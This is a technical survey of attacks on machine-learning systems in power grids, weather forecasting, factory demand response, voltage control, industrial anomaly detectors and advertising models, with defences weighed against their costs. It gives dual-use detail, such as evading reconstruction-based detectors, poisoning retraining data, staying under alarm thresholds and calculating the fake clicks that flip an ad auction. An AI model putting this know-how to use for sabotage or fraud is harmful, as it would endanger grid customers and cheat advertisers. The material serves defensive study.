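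Chu and colleagues then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the dispatch program, including ramp rates, reserve rules and emergency line ratings. The attacks still caused overloads only after a line had gone out of service, so the attacker would have to falsify measurements across much of the system and also physically disable a line. They conclude that physical damage is conceivable but would require an extremely sophisticated attacker.

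This is strong evidence that an undetected attack is not necessarily dangerous. It is weaker evidence about grids in general, because it comes from one synthetic network with ample spare capacity, and a grid that runs its lines closer to their limits would have less room for error. The result also covers only overloads, and an attacker might settle for raising costs or moving electricity prices, which is much easier. A utility can test its own network the same way by computing the schedule from falsified readings, applying it to the true loads, and checking whether anything exceeds its rating.

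### Falsified weather and a failed restoration

A utility restoring a local network after a blackout lacks the margin that protected the Texas model. Chao, Ma and Zhang simulated such a restoration in *Cyber Resilience of Three-phase Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2025), using a modified version of the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test network. In the simulation, the utility splits the feeder into four microgrids, each powered by its own inverters, and reconnects customers in up to four stages. It plans these stages from forecasts of each customer's demand.

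The forecasting models were two kinds of neural network that took the previous 72 hours of demand and weather as input. The attacker altered four weather variables (temperature, humidity, wind speed and wind direction) but not the demand history. An older attack changes one variable at every hour. Chao and colleagues' attack computes how sensitive the forecast error is to each individual entry, such as the humidity 31 hours ago, and changes only the few most influential entries. The attacker does not need access to the model's internals, because the sensitivities can be estimated by slightly varying the inputs and comparing the resulting forecasts.

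Concentrating the changes in a few entries made the attack stronger. Across all building types, changing ten well-chosen entries harmed one network's forecasts 2.4 times as much as the older attack did, and the other's 3.4 times as much. With the more sensitive network, the older attack raised the mean squared error for full-service restaurants by 1.18, while the new attack with ten entries raised it by 3.91. For homes with low consumption, the increases were only 0.07 and 0.17. As the number of entries rose from 10 to 100, the additional harm became progressively smaller.

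The attack affected the forecasts at seven buses. Chao and colleagues tested each restoration plan against the true loads and recorded the smallest number of altered entries that made a stage impossible to carry out:

| Microgrid | Altered entries needed | Stage that failed | Demand left unrestored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure found | None | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.2% |
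| 4 | 4 | 2 | 81.0% |

The older attack, with 72 altered entries, did not make microgrid 3 fail at all.

In the first stage of the plan for microgrid 4, actual demand differed from the planned figure by 21 kilowatts and nothing went wrong. In the second stage, the plan allowed for 2,822 kilowatts but actual demand was 2,844, a difference of 22, and the stage failed. The errors were almost the same size, but the inverter that balances the microgrid could supply any amount up to its maximum in the first stage and could change its output only by a limited step in the second. The plan reconnected customers in the same order with and without the attack, so an engineer who compared the switching sequence with the usual one would have seen nothing odd.

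However, the 22 kilowatts are less than 1% of the load, and a forecast for a small feeder can easily miss by more than that even when nobody has tampered with it. The simulation assumed a forecaster that is accurate until somebody attacks it. A real plan with so little slack would probably fail at times from ordinary forecast error. "Failed" here means that the calculation found no way to balance the power at every bus. Chao and colleagues did not simulate the seconds in which inverters trip and customers lose power. The study is better evidence that restoration plans need slack than that attackers are likely to exploit the lack of it.

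The weather services that supply utilities increasingly use learned models, so an attacker can target a forecast before it reaches the utility. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, Google's AI weather model, that changes less than 0.1% of the measurements the model starts from. A single polar-orbiting satellite contributes a larger share than that, and nearly a hundred such satellites are in orbit under the control of different countries. The altered measurements made GenCast forecast heat waves, storms and heavy rain that were not coming. They could also hide real events, as when altered data for 2005 made GenCast forecast that Hurricane Katrina would miss New Orleans. In tests under conditions ideal for the defender, the detection rate stayed below 3.1%.

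Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, also steered an AI weather model towards chosen forecasts. They kept their changes smooth, confined to one area and limited to a few variables, so that the altered weather would still look physically plausible.

In the GenCast study, Imgrund and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model completely. This is more realistic than usual because developers generally publish the leading weather models. A more important limitation is that they altered the finished grid of starting conditions. In practice, a false satellite reading first goes through data assimilation, which blends it with other observations and an earlier forecast and might dilute the change. They limited the size and spread of their changes to allow for this, but did not pass false readings through a working assimilation system.

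### Why the direction of an error can matter more than its size

Factories that use a lot of electricity can save money by moving production to hours when power is cheap, a practice called demand response. This requires forecasting prices, and an attacker could manipulate the forecast to alter a factory's production plan. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, July 2026) measures how much harm this could do.

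A convolutional neural network was trained on German day-ahead electricity prices from 2023 and 2024, with November 2024 kept for testing. It uses the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, solar power, and onshore and offshore wind to predict all 24 hourly prices at once. An optimiser then finds the cheapest production schedule that stays within the plant's storage capacity and its limits on changing output.

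Kortmann and Cramer gave the attacker full knowledge of the network and tried two attacks. The untargeted attack makes the forecast as wrong as possible. The mirror attack pulls it towards an upside-down version of the day's prices,

$$\hat{y} = \mu - 3\,(y - \mu)$$

where $y$ is the original forecast and $\mu$ its average over the day. Cheap hours then look expensive and expensive hours cheap, with the contrast tripled. In both cases a number called the attack rate limits how far each input can move. A rate of 1 allows a change of about one standard deviation.

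The untargeted attack produced forecast errors two to three times as large as the mirror attack did, but it cost the plant less. At an attack rate of 0.5, a simple model plant kept more than 70% of its demand-response savings under the untargeted attack and none under the mirror attack.

A small error in a price forecast can cost more than a large one if it changes which hour looks cheaper. For example, a plant needs one megawatt-hour and can buy it in either of two hours. The correct forecast is €40 for the first hour and €60 for the second. If an attacker adds €30 to both prices, the first hour still looks cheaper, so the plant buys then and pays €40, as it would have without the attack. If an attacker instead adds €11 to the first price and subtracts €11 from the second, the forecast becomes €51 and €49, so the plant waits and pays €60. The second error is about a third the size of the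 first, but it costs the plant an extra €20.

The same reasoning works for a full day. Suppose the plant has to use a fixed total of energy $E$, with $x_t$ used in hour $t$ at price $p_t$. If every price is wrong by the same amount $k$, the cost the optimiser computes for any schedule is

$$\sum_t (p_t + k)\,x_t = \sum_t p_t x_t + kE$$

The extra term is the same for every schedule, so it does not change which one is cheapest. This is only approximately true when the plant's efficiency varies with its output. The untargeted attack tended to shift the whole day's prices up or down, so much of its effect went into $k$. Geometrically, the possible schedules form a many-sided solid, and the best one is at a corner. A false forecast does harm only when it changes the prices relative to one another enough to make a different corner look best. The transformer in the Texas simulation escaped harm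 for a related reason, since the false readings never affected a limit that was constraining the schedule.

The harmful direction of error depends on the decision. A uniform error in prices is nearly harmless to this factory, but a uniform error in demand would be about the worst kind for a grid operator, who has to match total demand.

Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person looking at the inputs might not notice attacks at rates up to 0.1. Within that limit, demand response kept about 90% or more of its financial advantage over running at a constant rate. They also modelled four industrial processes, with these results for the mirror attack over the test month:

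| Process | Saved by demand response | Lost at attack rate 0.1 | Lost at attack rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At the higher rate, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices altogether. The effect of the attack also depended on the season. In summer, solar power gives German prices such a pronounced daily pattern that the mirror attack could not easily invert it, and savings remained even at a rate of 0.5. In winter, savings could fall to around zero.

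The 90% figure is reassuring but not a guarantee, because it depends on what two researchers thought a person would notice, and many plants probably have nobody looking at the inputs. The mirror attack is also a rule of thumb, and an attacker who knew the plant's storage and output limits could search directly for the forecast that leads to the costliest schedule. Kortmann and Cramer expect that such attacks might do more damage. However, a real attacker would seldom know the price model completely.

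For anyone testing such a system, the lesson is to stop at the decision and not at the forecast. A team that ranked these two attacks by forecast error would have put them in the wrong order. Chao and colleagues suggest a measure for restoration that follows this principle:

$$\text{impact index} = \frac{\text{share of demand left unrestored}}{\text{fewest altered inputs that cause a failure}}$$

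Microgrid 4 scores 0.81 / 4, or about 0.20, and microgrid 2 only 0.04, so microgrid 4 should get attention first. The index treats all inputs as equally hard to alter, although some are easier to alter than others, so a utility could reasonably give more weight to entries from a feed it does not control.

### What each defence costs and what defeats it

| Defence | Main cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
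| Authenticated feeds | Managing keys; replacing old field devices | False data at the source; stolen credentials |
| Independent sensors | Buying, siting and maintaining them | A shared location, network or supplier |
| Physical consistency checks | Little, beyond handling false alarms | Changes that obey the same physics |
| Forecasts from several sources | Subscriptions; resolving disagreements | False data that all the sources use |
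| Schedules that tolerate error | Reserves and lost flexibility, every day | Errors larger than the margin, or an outage at the same time |

Authentication protects a reading in transit, much as a signature protects a model update. It would stop the restoration attack where Chao and colleagues expect it, on the link between an outside weather service and the utility. It would not have helped if somebody did interfere with the thermometer at the Paris airport, because the station would have signed the false temperature. Nor does it help against a satellite operator who falsifies its own data. For the grid's meters, authentication secures a measurement, as the algebra above requires, only if the attacker also cannot tamper with the meter itself. For an outside feed, it is still usually the first defense to add, because it stops attackers who have access only to the network, and they are likely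 to be the most numerous.

An independent sensor can catch false readings that authentication misses. As an alternative to protecting meters, Bobba and colleagues consider having the operator verify selected angles separately. In the triangle, a trusted reading of the angle at bus 3 would expose the attack described earlier, which moved that angle by 0.1. It would miss an attack that moved only the angle at bus 2, by raising $f_{12}$ and lowering $f_{23}$, so the location of the sensors matters as much as their number. Location also matters for weather sensors. If two thermometers disagree, the utility learns that one of them is wrong, and with three it can use the middle reading. But three thermometers on the same mast, reporting through the same modem, offer little more protection than one, because a single fault or attack could affect them all.

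Consistency checks take so little effort that there is little excuse for leaving them out. The simplest reject impossible values, such as solar power at midnight or negative wind generation. Kortmann and Cramer removed such values from their own attacks because they would be easy to spot, and for the untargeted attack this sometimes removed a large part of the change. Limits on how fast demand can move between neighbouring buses also restrict what an attacker can do. A careful attacker stays within these limits, and false data injection does so by design. The low detection rates for GenCast suggest that more sophisticated statistical checks on weather data may not do much better.

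Combining several forecasts works well when only one of them is false. If seven forecasts count equally and an attacker lowers one by 70 megawatts, their average falls by only 10 megawatts. The median moves no further than the next forecast in order of value. Neither method helps if the forecasts share a weather feed, and even two separate weather companies may be running different software on the same satellite observations. Before paying for a second source, the buyer should ask where its data come from. Operators can also compare independent sources, and a sudden disagreement is a good reason to switch to a simpler forecast. Another option is to train the forecaster on altered inputs, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

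All these defences try to keep false data out or to recognise it. A schedule that tolerates error works even if nobody detects the false data, and it also covers honest mistakes, which are far more common. The best example is N-1 reliability, which operators adopted to survive equipment failures but which also reduces the effect of false data injection. For restoration, Chao and colleagues recommend letting the inverters with fixed output carry more of the load in the early stages, so that the balancing inverter has spare capacity for unexpected changes later. They also suggest chance-constrained planning, in which the plan must work with a stated probability, say 95%, over the range of loads that might occur. The operator should include deliberate errors in that range, because an attacker will look for the 5% of cases in which the plan fails.

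Making a plant more tolerant of attacks reduces the operator's savings every day, even when there is no attack. In the factory simulations, a plant with 5% spare capacity saved 3.2% of its electricity cost through demand response, and a plant with 50% saved 8.3%. The more flexible plant also had more to lose in absolute terms, and at attack rates above 0.35 it did worse than the less flexible one. A cautious owner could cap how much production a single day's forecast can move, but would give up some of the savings.

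## Hardening learned controllers and attack detectors

A learned controller reads the measurements and sets the devices itself, whereas a false forecast has to pass through a dispatch program or a restoration plan before it does any harm. One example is voltage control on a local network, where solar panels raise the voltage at noon, evening demand lowers it, and the utility has to keep it within about 5% of its nominal value.

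### How a learned voltage controller chooses an action

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, built a controller for the IEEE 123-bus feeder, the test network from the restoration study, with twenty solar systems added. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and learns from a numerical reward. Once an hour, the controller receives the voltage at every bus, the charge in each battery and the last settings of the other devices, then chooses new settings for capacitors, transformer taps, batteries and solar inverters.

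The reward is a sum of penalties for bad voltages, for wear on the devices and for energy lost in the lines, so a reward closer to zero is better. From it, a neural network learns a score $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward that will follow if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. Training pushes the scores towards the relation

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

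where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the state an hour later, and $\gamma$ (here 0.995) makes later rewards count slightly less. In service, the controller takes whichever action has the highest score.

An attacker who can alter $s$ can change the controller's action without modifying the network or the devices. Suppose that, on the true readings, raising a transformer's tap scores −9 and leaving it alone scores −7, so the controller leaves it alone. If falsely low voltage readings change these scores to −7 and −8 respectively, the controller raises the tap even though the street's voltage is already near its upper limit.

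### Training against the worst input

Adversarial training exposes a model to such inputs while it is still learning. In its general form, the designer looks for the model settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the evasion attack defined earlier, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the result. In practice the two alternate:

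1. Take a batch of training examples and give each a random change within the bound $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute how the error responds to each input. Move every input a small step in the direction that raises the error, then pull back any that has left the bound.
3. Repeat the second step several times. This search is called projected gradient descent (PGD). A cheaper method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one large step instead.
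4. Adjust $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered inputs, keeping the correct answers unchanged.
5. Start again with a new batch, because the adjusted model has new weak points.

PGD may miss the worst change, so the model trains against strong attacks and not necessarily the strongest. For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with absolute error, however, the inner problem has an exact answer:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\big|w\cdot(x+\delta)-y\big| = |w\cdot x-y| + \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

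Adversarial training therefore penalises large weights, which helps to explain both its benefit and its drawback. For example, two models might use the last two hourly readings to forecast electricity demand two hours ahead. One extrapolates the trend by taking three times the latest reading minus twice the previous one. The other averages the two readings. If demand rises from 100 to 104 megawatts in an hour and keeps rising at that rate, it will reach 112 two hours later. The first model predicts this exactly, while the second predicts 102, which is 10 megawatts too low.

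The absolute values of the first forecaster's weights add up to 5, and those of the second, more cautious forecaster add up to 1. If an attacker can shift each reading by $\varepsilon$, the forecasters' worst errors in this example are $5\varepsilon$ and $10+\varepsilon$, respectively. The cautious forecaster does better only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 2.5 megawatts. A designer who trains against a much larger attack than anyone could carry out loses accuracy without any benefit.

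### What the training achieved on the 123-bus network

Chung and Zhang let the attacker change each voltage reading by up to 0.1, where 1 is the nominal voltage, but not the battery charge or device settings. This is a generous allowance. The permitted band runs from 0.95 to 1.05, so the attacker can make a bus at its lower limit appear to be at its upper one. They trained one controller normally, one against FGSM and one against PGD. The attacks began after 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes and occurred about half the time, so that the controller could first learn how the network behaves. Each test covered 50 simulated days:

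| Controller | Attack in the test | Average daily reward | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | −7.11 | 650 |
| Normal | FGSM | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Normal | PGD | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| Trained against FGSM | FGSM | −9.43 | 0 |
| Trained against FGSM | PGD | −10.35 | 257 |
| Trained against PGD | FGSM | −9.16 | 0 |
| Trained against PGD | PGD | −8.49 | 0 |

FGSM reduced the normal controller's reward more, but PGD caused 81% more violations. The reward also counts wear and energy losses, so it can fall sharply even when nobody is in danger. A team that ranked the attacks by reward would have trained against FGSM and ended up with the controller that still had 257 violations. PGD also made smaller changes to the readings. Only 44% of its false readings were at the maximum, compared with 92% for FGSM, so a simple check for large jumps would catch fewer of them.

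Training against the stronger attack also protected the controller against the weaker one, but the reverse was only partly true. The result is encouraging, but some of the improvement may come from better training in general. The normal controller broke the voltage limits 650 times with no attack, and both hardened controllers earned better rewards than it did on unaltered readings (−6.88 and −6.73). The tests also used the same bound and the same two attack methods as the training. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, warn that adversarial training can overfit to the attacks used in training and requires a lot of computation for large forecasting models.

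### The cost on ordinary days

Wind forecasting gives the clearest measurements of what this protection costs. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) compares a model that predicts Germany's total wind power from weather maps with models for single wind farms. The attacker could change wind speeds by at most about 0.5 metres per second. The errors are percentages of installed capacity:

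| Model | Training | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Normal | 5.24% | 46.18% |
| Germany | Adversarial | 6.22% | 7.77% |
| Single farms | Normal | 12.90% | 15.30% |
| Single farms | Adversarial | 13.24% | 14.99% |

For the national model, the training removed most of the damage and made everyday forecasts about a fifth worse. The single-farm models lost slightly more accuracy on honest data than they gained under attack. Judged by average error alone, the training pays for itself if the national model is under attack more than about 2.5% of the time, while the farm models would have to be under attack more than half the time. (An attacker would choose the hours when errors cost most, which lowers both figures.)

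The linear formula suggests why the two kinds of model differ. The national model takes in thousands of wind speeds, and many tiny changes can add up if they all push the forecast the same way. Random noise within the same limit mostly cancels out. It left the national model's error at 5.22%, so a test with random noise would not have shown that the model is very fragile.

Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy. *FEMUS-Nowcast* (2025), which predicts solar power from photographs of the sky, reports no loss. Its developers attacked only a fifth of the training data, whereas the wind models trained entirely on attacked examples. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found that errors on unattacked data fell on three of four datasets and rose slightly on the fourth, and they credit the improvement to less overfitting. An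 operator has to measure the effect on its own data.

False sensor readings can make a learned controller waste power or damage equipment. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, simulated two turbines, one behind the other, with a controller that turns them slightly out of the wind to keep the front one's wake off the rear one. They trained controllers and attackers in turn, each against the latest version of the other. In the worst case they tested, the best of these controllers still produced 7.9% more power than turbines that simply face the wind, while a controller trained on ordinary sensor noise produced 39% less. One attacker made the rear turbine's output read zero, and the noise-trained controller responded with turns so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine.

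But performance on unaltered readings generally fell from round to round, and the ninth controller could effectively no longer work without an attacker. Quick and colleagues also caution that training from another random starting point would almost certainly give different results. Because the last version is not necessarily the best, a developer who uses this method should keep every version and test each one on unaltered data.

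### Safety filters and false measurements

The wind-farm simulation also included a conventional controller that calculates its settings from a model of the wake. Because of its design, false readings could at worst make it fall back to facing the turbines into the wind. A safety filter is meant to give a learned controller a similar guarantee.

The filter checks each action before the equipment receives it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines the ideal filter as one that leaves every safe action alone and replaces every unsafe one. A common design chooses the nearest permitted action,

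$$a_{\text{executed}} = \arg\min_{a \,\in\, A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert a - a_{\text{proposed}}\rVert$$

where $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains the actions that keep the system within its limits from state $s$. This is stricter than a penalty in the reward, which a controller may accept in exchange for something else. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) accordingly classes safety layers in voltage control as hard limits that apply at every instant, and penalties as soft ones.

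Suppose the voltage at a bus is 1.03, the limit is 1.05, and running an inverter at full reactive output would add 0.04. The controller proposes 80% of full output, which would bring the voltage to 1.062. The filter reduces the output to 50%, which brings the voltage to the limit of 1.05.

On a real network, the set of safe actions is harder to compute. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, screens each proposed action by quickly simulating its consequences, and finds that methods built for safety alone are too conservative. *FAITH* (2026) trains a neural network to imitate the nearest-action calculation, which requires heavy computation when there are many devices to set. The neural network is faster, but its guarantee holds only to within its approximation error.

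All these filters depend on $s$. If an attacker makes the bus voltage read 1.00 when it is 1.03, the filter calculates that 80% output would give 1.032 and allows the action. The calculation is correct, but the reading is false, so the true voltage rises to 1.062.

One remedy is to require safety for every state consistent with the sensor readings. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, work out this set of states when an attacker controls too many sensors for the true state to be recovered. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents a method for choosing the nearest action that satisfies the safety limits for all of these states.

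This caution can also cause unnecessary corrections. If readings may be wrong by 0.03, the filter has to treat the false 1.00 as a possible 1.03, and it correctly stops at 50%. But it also has to treat an accurate 1.03 as a possible 1.06, so it will make the inverter lower the voltage when nothing is wrong. With errors of up to 0.1, as in the 123-bus study, a single reading of 1.00 could mean anything from 0.90 to 1.10. That range is twice as wide as the permitted band, so no adjustment can bring every possible voltage within the band, and the filter has to switch to a fallback. Past measurements and independent sensors help by ruling out some of the possibilities. A safety filter therefore works best alongside the protected meters described earlier, rather than in place of them.

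### Traffic signals

Traffic lights already have a safety filter. A signal cabinet normally contains a conflict monitor, a separate circuit that sets the lights flashing if crossing streams of traffic both get a green. It checks the lamps, not traffic data, so false reports about vehicles can't affect it. As long as it works, an attack on the software that times the lights mainly causes delays, although these are serious when they hold up an ambulance.

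In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues studied a system sponsored by the U.S. Department of Transportation that plans green times from the positions and speeds that cars broadcast. A car that fakes a late arrival can hold a green light for an empty road while other drivers queue. A single car sending false data could make traffic flow 23.4% worse than it would without the system. The planning algorithm was hand-written, so the weakness came from trusting the broadcasts, not from machine learning.

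Learned traffic signal controllers can have the same weakness. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) trained groups of simulated cars to send false information so that they would get through faster. The attack worked, but less well as more cars joined. Unlike most attackers of infrastructure, drivers who did this would benefit on every trip. Signed broadcasts would not stop the owner of a real car from lying about its position, but an induction loop in the road or a camera can check where the car is.

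### Detectors that learn what normal looks like

Water companies and factories can also train a model to recognise trouble. A common type is the autoencoder, a neural network in two parts. The encoder $E$ compresses a set of readings into a few numbers, and the decoder $D$ tries to rebuild the readings from them. Engineers train it on normal operation, so it learns the usual relations between instruments, such as a tank's level rising when its inlet pump runs. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is too large:

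$$\lVert D(E(x)) - x\rVert > \tau$$

If someone freezes the level reading while the pump is running, the autoencoder reconstructs that combination poorly and the error rises. The method needs no examples of attacks, which is its main advantage where few exist.

Erba and colleagues showed in 2020 how to hide attacks from reconstruction-based detectors, in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. Replaying normal readings worked badly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, because the replayed values no longer matched the unaltered ones. Choosing false values that fit the relations the detector had learned worked much better. On data from a water distribution testbed, changing the readings of 4 of 82 sensors cut the share of attack data that the detector caught from 68% to 12%. An attacker who did not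 know the detector could train a separate autoencoder to turn suspicious readings into normal-looking ones.

A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai attacked the training instead, in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. Plants change with age and season, so operators often retrain their detectors on recent data. An attacker who controls a sensor can feed in gradually stranger readings until the retrained detector accepts the planned attack as normal.

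Work from 2026 increasingly treats the detector and the model it protects as one system. These experiments use electricity data, so applying their results to a water plant is an extrapolation. Anand and Pappas replace the fixed bound $\varepsilon$ with a more practical limit, allowing the attacker any change that does not set off the alarm. They trained a model to forecast one customer's consumption 12 hours ahead, attacked it up to the alarm threshold, and retrained it on the results. With an autoencoder as the detector, the retrained model's error per unit of falsification was about 10% lower than after conventional adversarial training.

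They also compared the autoencoder with a simpler detector that measures the forecast's own error, and preferred the autoencoder by the same measure. An operator should probably care more about the total error an attacker can cause without an alarm, and on that the autoencoder did worse. Undetected attacks raised the average error from about 46 kilowatts to 225 with the autoencoder and to 108 with the simpler detector. The autoencoder also gave four or five false alarms a month, while the simpler detector gave two or three a year. The attacks differed in their settings, so this is not a strict comparison, but it is a reason to ask a vendor how much damage an attack can do without triggering an alarm.

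The simpler detector has a weakness that needs no knowledge of the forecasting model. An accurate forecaster's output tends to grow in proportion to its inputs, so an attacker can multiply all the recent readings by roughly

$$1 + \frac{\tau}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where $\lVert y\rVert$ is the overall size of the demand to be forecast, and stay just under the alarm. If demand is 1,000 kilowatts in each of 12 hours, $\lVert y\rVert$ is about 3,460. With the threshold of 400 that Anand and Pappas used, the attacker can inflate every reading by about 11%. The attacker does need to know the threshold, which is a reason to keep it out of manuals and shared logs.

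A forecaster still needs an input after an alarm, so the system built by Shi and colleagues repairs a suspicious input instead of discarding it. Six small models each check different evidence, such as the timing of the readings or the consistency of the forecasts, and a seventh determines whether to accept the input. If it rejects the input, a smoothing program finds a similar clean period from the same customer and uses it to set how much of the variation to remove. The repair reduced the distortion in the inputs by up to 83%. Detection and repair together took at most 14.5 milliseconds, within the 16 that Shi and colleagues allow for control messages.

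The system does not retrain itself in service, which prevents the attack that Kravchik and colleagues used. But it compares new readings with a rolling record of those it has accepted, and an attacker might still shift that record by changing the readings slowly enough.

### Why most alarms are false

Shi and colleagues report an F1 score above 0.91 in every test of their best detector. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. The second share depends on how common attacks are, and they are rare in a working plant.

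Take a detector that makes one check a minute, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a 90% chance of catching an attack. A year has 525,600 minutes, so it gives about 526 false alarms. If there are five attacks a year and each caught attack counts as one alarm, it gives 4.5 real ones:

$$\frac{5\times 0.9}{5\times 0.9 + 525{,}600\times 0.001} = \frac{4.5}{530.1}\approx 0.85\%$$

Fewer than one in a hundred alarms in the plant signals a real attack, so the detector's F1 there is about 0.02. On a test set with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 normal cases, the same detector would catch 900 attacks with one false alarm and score an F1 of 0.95.

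The operator would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 117,000 checks for half the alarms to be real. Raising the threshold enough to reach that rate would let an attacker do more without triggering an alarm. Waiting for three alarms in a row helps less than it seems to, because a faulty sensor tends to stay faulty for the next two minutes.

A second check that does not share the first one's sensors is usually a better use of effort. If it wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms and rightly confirms 90% of the real ones, about five false alarms and four real ones remain each year. The operator then has about nine cases a year to investigate properly, instead of ten a week. Until a detector is about that accurate, its alarms should trigger easy, reversible responses, such as comparing two instruments, and should not shut down a pump.

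### How explanations can help attackers

Staff who must sort through hundreds of alarms will want to know what caused each one. Explanation tools help by scoring each input's influence on the result. An attacker could use the same scores to choose which readings to change, as with the sensitivities in the restoration study, but without needing to probe the model.

*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026), a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested whether explanations of a model's decisions help attackers. The tests covered intrusion detectors, industrial vision systems and models that classify disturbances in the power supply. Explanations helped attackers evade models, poison training data more efficiently and copy models. The problem is likely to grow because the EU's AI Act requires transparency from high-risk systems, and operators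 may have to show explanations to auditors and contractors.

Research on this subject is still at an early stage. Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2024) reviewed 34 papers on such attacks in an earlier survey, also titled *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, and found only one that used explanations, to identify the two inputs that mattered most to an intrusion detector. They also tried to rerun published attacks, but several attempts failed because of missing files and outdated software. Published success rates in this field therefore deserve some caution, whether or not the attacks use explanations.

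Staff who handle alarms need explanations every day, whereas an attack may never come, so it makes more sense to restrict access to explanations than to withhold them from staff. As with network diagrams, this means limiting who can request them and recording who does. Sánchez Collado also tested a moving-target defence, which spreads a detector's reliance over more inputs and removes fragile correlations. It made the detector significantly more robust with little overhead.

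## Keeping fake clicks and traffic out of advertising models

Anyone with a browser can add to an advertising platform's click log, whereas an attacker who wants to mislead a water plant's detector first has to reach its sensors. A CTR model treats each view in the log as a training example, labelled 1 if a click followed and 0 if none did, so a fake event that gets past the filter can add a false label to the training data as well as a false charge to an advertiser's bill.

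### Who fakes traffic and what the model learns from it

Google's *Invalid clicks* mentions clicks that raise an advertiser's costs and clicks that inflate a publisher's profits. Some advertisers have a third motive, which is to make the model misjudge an advert.

| Who does it | Fake events | Who pays for them | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A publisher or ad network | Views and clicks in its own advertising space | Advertisers | Visitors there click more than real people do |
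| A rival draining a budget | Clicks on a competitor's advert | The competitor | The competitor's advert is better than it is |
| An advertiser promoting itself | Clicks on its own advert | The advertiser | Its advert is better than it is |
| An advertiser demoting a competitor | Views of the competitor's advert without clicks | Nobody, if the competitor pays per click | The competitor's advert is worse than it is |

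The seller committing the fraud may be an ad network rather than the publisher. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026) studied the software kits that ad networks supply to app developers and found that some activate splash adverts, the full-screen adverts that appear when an app opens. The practice was widespread and hard to detect. A developer can therefore send false clicks without knowing it.

When an attacker clicks on a rival's adverts to drain its budget, every fake click that the filter misses also raises the rival's predicted click-through rate, so the rival wins more auctions until the budget runs out. An attacker who wants to damage the rival's ranking does better to load the advert many times and never click.

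### How few fake events it takes

Suppose advert A bids $1.00 per click and has 200 clicks in 10,000 views, while B bids $1.20 and has 150 clicks in 10,000 views. If the platform predicts CTR by simply dividing clicks by views, A's score is $20 per thousand views and B's is $18, so A wins. To overtake A, B's owner needs $k$ fake clicks such that

$$1.20\times\frac{150+k}{10{,}000} > 0.020$$

The smallest whole number that works is 17, and it is still 17 if each fake click brings an extra view with it.

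| Record | A's score per thousand views | B's score per thousand views | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $20.00 | $18.00 | A |
| 17 fake clicks on B | $20.00 | $20.04 | B |
| 1,112 fake views of A, no clicks | Just under $18.00 | $18.00 | B |

If a filter removes 90% of fake clicks, B's owner has to send about 170 for 17 to get through. This takes ten times the work, but the owner still pays at most $20.40 because the platform charges only for the 17 clicks it accepts.

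The result would not look suspicious either, because an advert with a true CTR of 1.5% gets 167 or more clicks in 10,000 views about 9% of the time by chance. If both adverts had a million views, B would need 1,667 fake clicks. That is nearly 14 times the usual random variation, so a simple statistical check would detect them. New adverts are therefore the easiest to promote with fake clicks, because they have few views.

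As in the earlier auction example, the attack is hard to detect from the platform's income, which falls only from $18.00 to $17.96 per thousand genuine views even though people click 25% less.

However, this promotion soon wears off, because once B is winning, it collects genuine views, which users click at its true rate. After about 200 of them, its score falls back to A's. To keep B ahead, its owner must keep adding about one fake click for every 600 views. Fake views of A can do more lasting damage, because when A stops winning, it also stops collecting the genuine views that would correct its record. With a margin as thin as the one in the table, a short run of bad luck for B would bring A back, but a few hundred more fake views of A would make that much less likely.

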